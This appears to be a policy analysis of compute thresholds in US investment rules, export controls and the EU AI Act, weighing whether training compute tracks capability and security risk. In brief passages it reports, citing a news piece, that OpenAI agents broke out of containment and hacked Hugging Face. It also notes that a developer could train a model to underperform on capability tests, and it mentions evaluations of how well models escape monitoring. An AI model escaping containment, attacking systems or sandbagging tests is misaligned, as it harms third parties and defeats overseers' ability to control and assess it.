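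Treasury counts all operations alike, whatever their precision. If a developer trains a model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the number of operations hardly changes, so the investment stays in the same tier even though an H100 could in principle finish the work in half the time. Executive Order 14110 did not weight operations by precision either, so reaching its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits but about 50,000 at 8 bits.

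The current lines are based on two measures, TPP and performance density. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Entry | Which chips it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

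Chips below 4,800 TPP escape both entries if their makers do not design or market them for data centres.

The original 2022 US export control test for chips combined processing performance with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing performance but had a slower connection, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed from the test and, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, replaced it with performance density. The new test covered the H800. It also stopped makers from staying below the processing performance threshold of 4,800 by selling several small, dense chips in place of one large one.

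An exporter whose chip crosses the line needs a licence for certain destinations, and the customer's nationality can matter as much as its address. In June 2026 Holland & Knight (2026) reported guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that chips in both entries need a licence when they go to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS can still grant a licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

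#### What Treasury borrowed

Treasury's 2024 rule takes its semiconductor parameters from export controls. According to the law firm Robinson Cole's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect* (2025), Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that designs chips meeting the parameters of ECCN 3A090.a. They must report investments in companies that design less advanced chips.

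Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a data-centre chip that performs 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,000. If the chip measures 800 square millimetres, its performance density is 5.0, so it falls under 3A090.b and an American investor must report the investment. At 600 square millimetres, the density rises to 6.7, which puts the chip under 3A090.a and makes the investment illegal.

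Treasury also uses the export-control definition of a supercomputer. The ban covers companies that develop or produce a supercomputer with advanced chips that reaches 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. The 64-bit threshold equals 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, though AI training uses much shorter numbers, which chips process faster.

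### From speed to quantity

A speed limit on hardware becomes a limit on training only when combined with time. An H100 in a real training run might sustain 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. For a cluster of 10,000:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The same cluster passes Treasury's reporting line of 10^23 in about seven hours and would need 289 days to reach 10^26.

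The newest compute line came into force on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and Morrison Foerster both give the line as 12 million aggregate TPP. Before the rule, a Chinese developer that could not import an H100 could legally rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export.

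The 12 million TPP line is equivalent to about 760 H100s. This estimate uses the White House's conversion for the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted small shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the line by dividing the chips among linked buildings. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

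The line limits computing capacity but does not cap total operations. A customer renting 758 H100s, just under the line, would pass 10^23 operations in about four days and 10^25 in a little over a year. By then, an American could no longer invest in the customer, even though the data centre would never have needed a licence under this rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule appeared less than a month after Treasury proposed dropping the compute thresholds from its own investment rule. The two decisions are compatible because a data centre operator knows how many chips it rents out, whereas an investor has to rely on a developer's account of past training.

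### Two models under every regime

This example uses two language models trained on general text, one with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, like DeepSeek-V3's main run, and one with 3 × 10^25. A Chinese company develops them and offers them in the EU. For Executive Order 14110 and the weights control, the developer is an American company instead.

| Regime | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations |
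|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 2024 rule | Investor must report | Investment banned |
| Treasury's 2026 proposal (not yet in force) | Investment banned | Investment banned |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No report on the model | No report on the model |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose duties | Presumption of systemic risk; notification |
| ECCN 4E091 (rescinded) | No licence | No licence |
| ECCN 3A090 | Depends on the chips | Depends on the chips |
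| Remote-access rule | Depends on the capacity rented | Depends on the capacity rented |

The larger model's training compute would have been less than a third of the order's reporting threshold, but it is three times the threshold for both Treasury's ban and the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The chip controls don't depend on either model's training compute because they apply to the hardware before any model is trained on it.

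Under the remote-access rule, whether the data centre's suppliers need a licence depends on how quickly the company trains the model. To train the smaller model in 90 days, the company would need about 1,060 H100s, or 16.8 million TPP, and the suppliers would need a licence. Training it in 180 days would take half as many chips, or 8.4 million TPP, and the suppliers would not need one. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP. The larger model would take more than three years to train on a cluster small enough to stay under the threshold.

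## Whether training compute indicates capability and national security risk

A ban at 10^25 operations depends on the claims that training compute tracks a model's capability and that capability tracks the threat the model poses to national security. Researchers have measured the link between compute and capability in some detail. They have much less evidence linking capability to risk, and for some of the systems that concern Treasury, that link hardly exists.

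### The debate in 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using compute thresholds as an initial filter. Regulators would use training compute, which is easy to calculate and available early, to find models that might be dangerous, then examine those models with tests and risk assessments. This can work even if compute is a poor measure of risk, as long as few dangerous general-purpose models fall below the threshold and the models above it are few enough to examine. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, and they don't think regulators should use it alone to decide what a developer must do.

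Treasury's reporting tier fits this description because a report lets officials look at the deal. The ban does not, because it makes investment in a model above 10^25 operations illegal without anyone examining the model. The investor also can't argue that the model is harmless, whereas a developer can under the EU AI Act. So one can accept Heim and Koessler's whole argument and still think the ban relies too heavily on a single number.

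Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued against thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and called hard-coded thresholds shortsighted. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale.

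Neither side thought compute was a good measure of risk. They disagreed about whether the relationship between compute and risk was stable enough for regulators to use, which in 2024 was largely a matter of judgement. There are now better estimates of how fast that relationship changes.

### How fast the number loses its meaning

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. To measure its growth, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one capability scale. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related a model's position on the scale, C, to its training compute, F:

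C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. It averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

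e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The equation also supports the claim that capability rises with compute. With k at 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. The best models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so a tenfold increase in compute equals about eight months of progress. The model trained with more compute will usually be better if both models use the same recipe, but it may well not be if they were trained two years apart.

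If a model needed 10^25 operations to train in January 2025, when Treasury's rule took effect, an equally capable model would need about 3 × 10^23 by December 2026, a roughly 31-fold drop in 23 months. The requirement would reach 10^23 in the summer of 2027, about 2.6 years after the rule took effect. If compute were the only test, an American could then invest in the developer of such a model without filing a report.

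The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three Llama generations were 4, 5 and 20, and the full range was 1 (no improvement) to 50.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^25 in January 2025 | Time to fall from 10^25 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | Never |
| 4 times | 7 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 3 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
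| 20 times | 3 × 10^22 | 1.5 years |
| 50 times | 6 × 10^21 | 1.2 years |

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Ho and colleagues doubted the estimate from Llama 3.1, which produced the fastest rate, but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, although it might improve faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. When they tracked the models with the best recipes at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

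Still, even a fourfold yearly gain brings the compute required below 10^24 in under two years. Treasury would have to revise its threshold about once a year to keep it tied to roughly the same capability.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the company's Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan, who was also first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

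According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, then lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for some of the Opus models. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26 operations.

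If people who follow Anthropic closely overestimated its compute, an investor working from chip counts and rental prices will probably estimate a private Hangzhou company's compute no more accurately. An overestimate could lead the investor to abandon a legal deal. The developer's own figures are therefore more valuable, but the developer has a motive to understate them.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a law relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers because it thinks its training is more efficient than theirs.

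McCandlish's example was a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the site, and that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold of its law, SB 53. McCandlish blames the law's compute threshold, but the duty to report also depends on the kind of harm done, so a lower compute threshold might not have been enough to require a report.

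### More models above the line, better models below it

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals). Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the number above 10^26 may grow more slowly than public estimates of compute implied.

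A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year as developers use more compute, and the models just below it improve as developers use compute more efficiently. Officials who want to cover only the leading companies would need to raise the threshold as more models cross it. Officials who want to prevent access to a particular dangerous capability would need to lower it as that capability requires less compute. The commenters who asked Treasury for a ban at 10^26 had the first aim, while Anthropic now recommends lowering the threshold to 10^25. Both positions are reasonable, but no single threshold can satisfy both.

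### Distillation and inference compute

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because a student model's own training compute understates the computation behind its abilities. Treasury also counts the compute used to train the teacher model, which can overstate that computation.

Suppose a company builds a translation model with one billion parameters for mobile phones and trains it on one trillion tokens generated by a teacher model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Training the translation model itself takes 6 × 10^21 operations, well below the reporting line. But its legal total includes the teacher's training compute, which brings it to just over 2 × 10^25, so the ban applies. A larger model with 50 billion parameters, trained on the same teacher's output, might write software nearly as well as the teacher and would also have a total of about 2 × 10^25. That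 total greatly overstates what the translation model can do. Leaving out the teacher's compute, however, would understate the larger model's capability.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. A company can therefore remove a model's safeguards, or adapt it to a new purpose, without noticeably changing the model's total training compute.

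Total training compute excludes inference compute, the computation spent when people use a finished model, though reasoning models depend on it. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16 at its high setting, above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, a much larger model that answers directly. Some of o1-mini's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which counts as training, and the rest depends on how long the user lets it work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

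A model's abilities can change after an investor makes a deal. An intelligence agency with thousands of chips may get more out of a model than the start-up that trained it could. Export controls on chips and remote access can limit such use to some extent, but a training-compute threshold cannot. The controls restrict hardware whether it is used to train a model or to run one.

### From capability to national security risk

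The link between capability and risk is clearest in cybersecurity. A model that is good at writing and debugging software has many of the skills needed to break into it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that AI models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. An investor who knows that a Chinese developer has trained a large, broadly capable model therefore knows something relevant to this threat, even if nobody designed the model for hacking.

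Surveillance is different. Suppose a face-recognition network takes 2.4 × 10^10 operations to process one photograph. Training takes about three times as many per photograph because of the backward pass. If the developer runs through 17 million photographs 20 times, the total is:

3 × (2.4 × 10^10) × (17 × 10^6) × 20 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 operations

That is about 4,000 times below Treasury's reporting threshold, and a single H100 could do the training within a few days. The harm the network does depends on how many cameras feed it and who receives the matches. The same is largely true of a small network that steers a drone towards a target. A compute threshold low enough to cover such systems would also cover ordinary university coursework.

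A compute threshold can also cover models that pose less of a security risk. If the video generators Kling and Seedance did take more than 10^25 operations to train, which Epoch AI could not rule out, the ban would treat their developers like the developer of a model that can plan a cyberattack. Capability also varies by task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, which would matter to a military that wanted to analyse satellite photographs.

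#### The biological threshold

Treasury's separate line of 10^24 for biological models recognises that the scale of a worrying model depends on what it learns from. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, is a useful test. It is a model of DNA, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, each standing for one letter of genetic code. The usual formula gives:

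6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

If a Chinese company had trained the model, Treasury's rule would ban American investment in the company. Under the general threshold of 10^25 operations, American investors would only have had to report the investment. Training a smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, took an estimated 10^23 operations almost exactly, which is too close to the reporting threshold to determine whether the model exceeds it.

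The lower threshold covers the largest biological sequence models, which the general threshold would miss. But it doesn't account for which sequences a model is trained on. To make misuse harder, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Including them would barely have changed the number of operations, but might have made the model more dangerous. A general language model that could guide a novice through laboratory work would be subject only to the 10^25 threshold, even if it were the greater biological threat.

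#### What the tests of intended use add

Defenders of the 2024 rule can answer that Treasury never relied on compute alone. The rule's intended-use tests cover the face-recognition network regardless of its size, while the compute thresholds cover general-purpose models that a military could later adapt, even if their developers have no military customers now. A large training run is also harder to hide than a developer's intentions because it leaves records of chips, power and spending.

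The test based on intended use addresses the complaint that compute thresholds miss small dangerous systems well, but it doesn't exempt harmless large ones. A deal is banned if it meets either test, so a second test can only widen the ban, and the video generators remain covered whatever their developers intend. A small general-purpose model that a company quietly plans to sell to the army could also go unnoticed, since it is below the compute thresholds and the investor may never learn of the plan.

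### What could replace a fixed number

Several measures would describe a model's abilities better than training compute, but most would be harder for an American investor to apply to a Chinese company before signing a deal.

Treasury could publish a new compute threshold every year, and an investor could look it up. But if Treasury lowered the threshold because training had become more efficient, a model trained two years earlier could end up above it without having changed. To avoid that, the threshold would have to depend on when the developer trained the model, and the investor would have to establish that date as well.

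A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold including all models within a factor of ten of that run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number. But companies keep their largest runs secret. If Treasury estimated the largest run at three times its true size, the threshold would also be three times too high. A relative threshold also rises as the largest run grows, even while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls.

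Capability tests come closest to measuring what the government wants to know. An investor could download an open-weight Chinese model and have a specialist firm test it, without relying on the developer's word. That wouldn't work for an unreleased model, or for one the company plans to train with the investor's money. Scores also depend on the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of inference compute, so a rule would have to specify all of them. And a company that wanted American investment could train its model to do badly on the test.

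According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic proposes that evaluations of the leading laboratories combine tests of a finished model's capabilities with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. A venture capital fund buying a minority stake in a Chinese company would have little chance of arranging such access.

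**Rules on companies.** A rule could apply to developers above a certain revenue or research budget. *Trust but Verify* treats which companies to cover as one of the first decisions California faces in carrying out SB 53, which puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Investors would find this the easiest measure to apply because they already examine a company's accounts. But a revenue threshold could miss start-ups that train a powerful model before they have any revenue. A large company could also avoid the rule by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, unless the rule counted the whole group.

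Government lists remove the calculation altogether. An investor can check the Entity List in minutes, but officials would have to identify each dangerous company and keep the list current as new ones appear.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

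Kaplan objects that developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, so perplexity scores leave out much of what makes recent models capable. For example, Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical scores for predicting text but reached 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers a safety risk in itself.

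Perplexity would work even less well as a measure in investment law. It depends on the text used for the test, and companies use different texts. A Chinese developer could stay under a legal limit by choosing difficult text or testing an early copy of the model, either of which would give a poor score. The investor would need access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and a standard test, which no regulator has yet written.

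The flat ban in Treasury's 2026 proposal has no compute threshold, so investors would not have to measure training compute. Improvements in efficiency, distillation and inference compute could not make such a ban outdated, and a Chinese company could not get around it by understating its compute. However, the ban would treat a photo filter the same as a frontier model, although American money adds little to any threat from the filter. Investors would still have work to do. Rhodium Group describes layers of questions that companies will have to answer to find out whether the proposal covers them.
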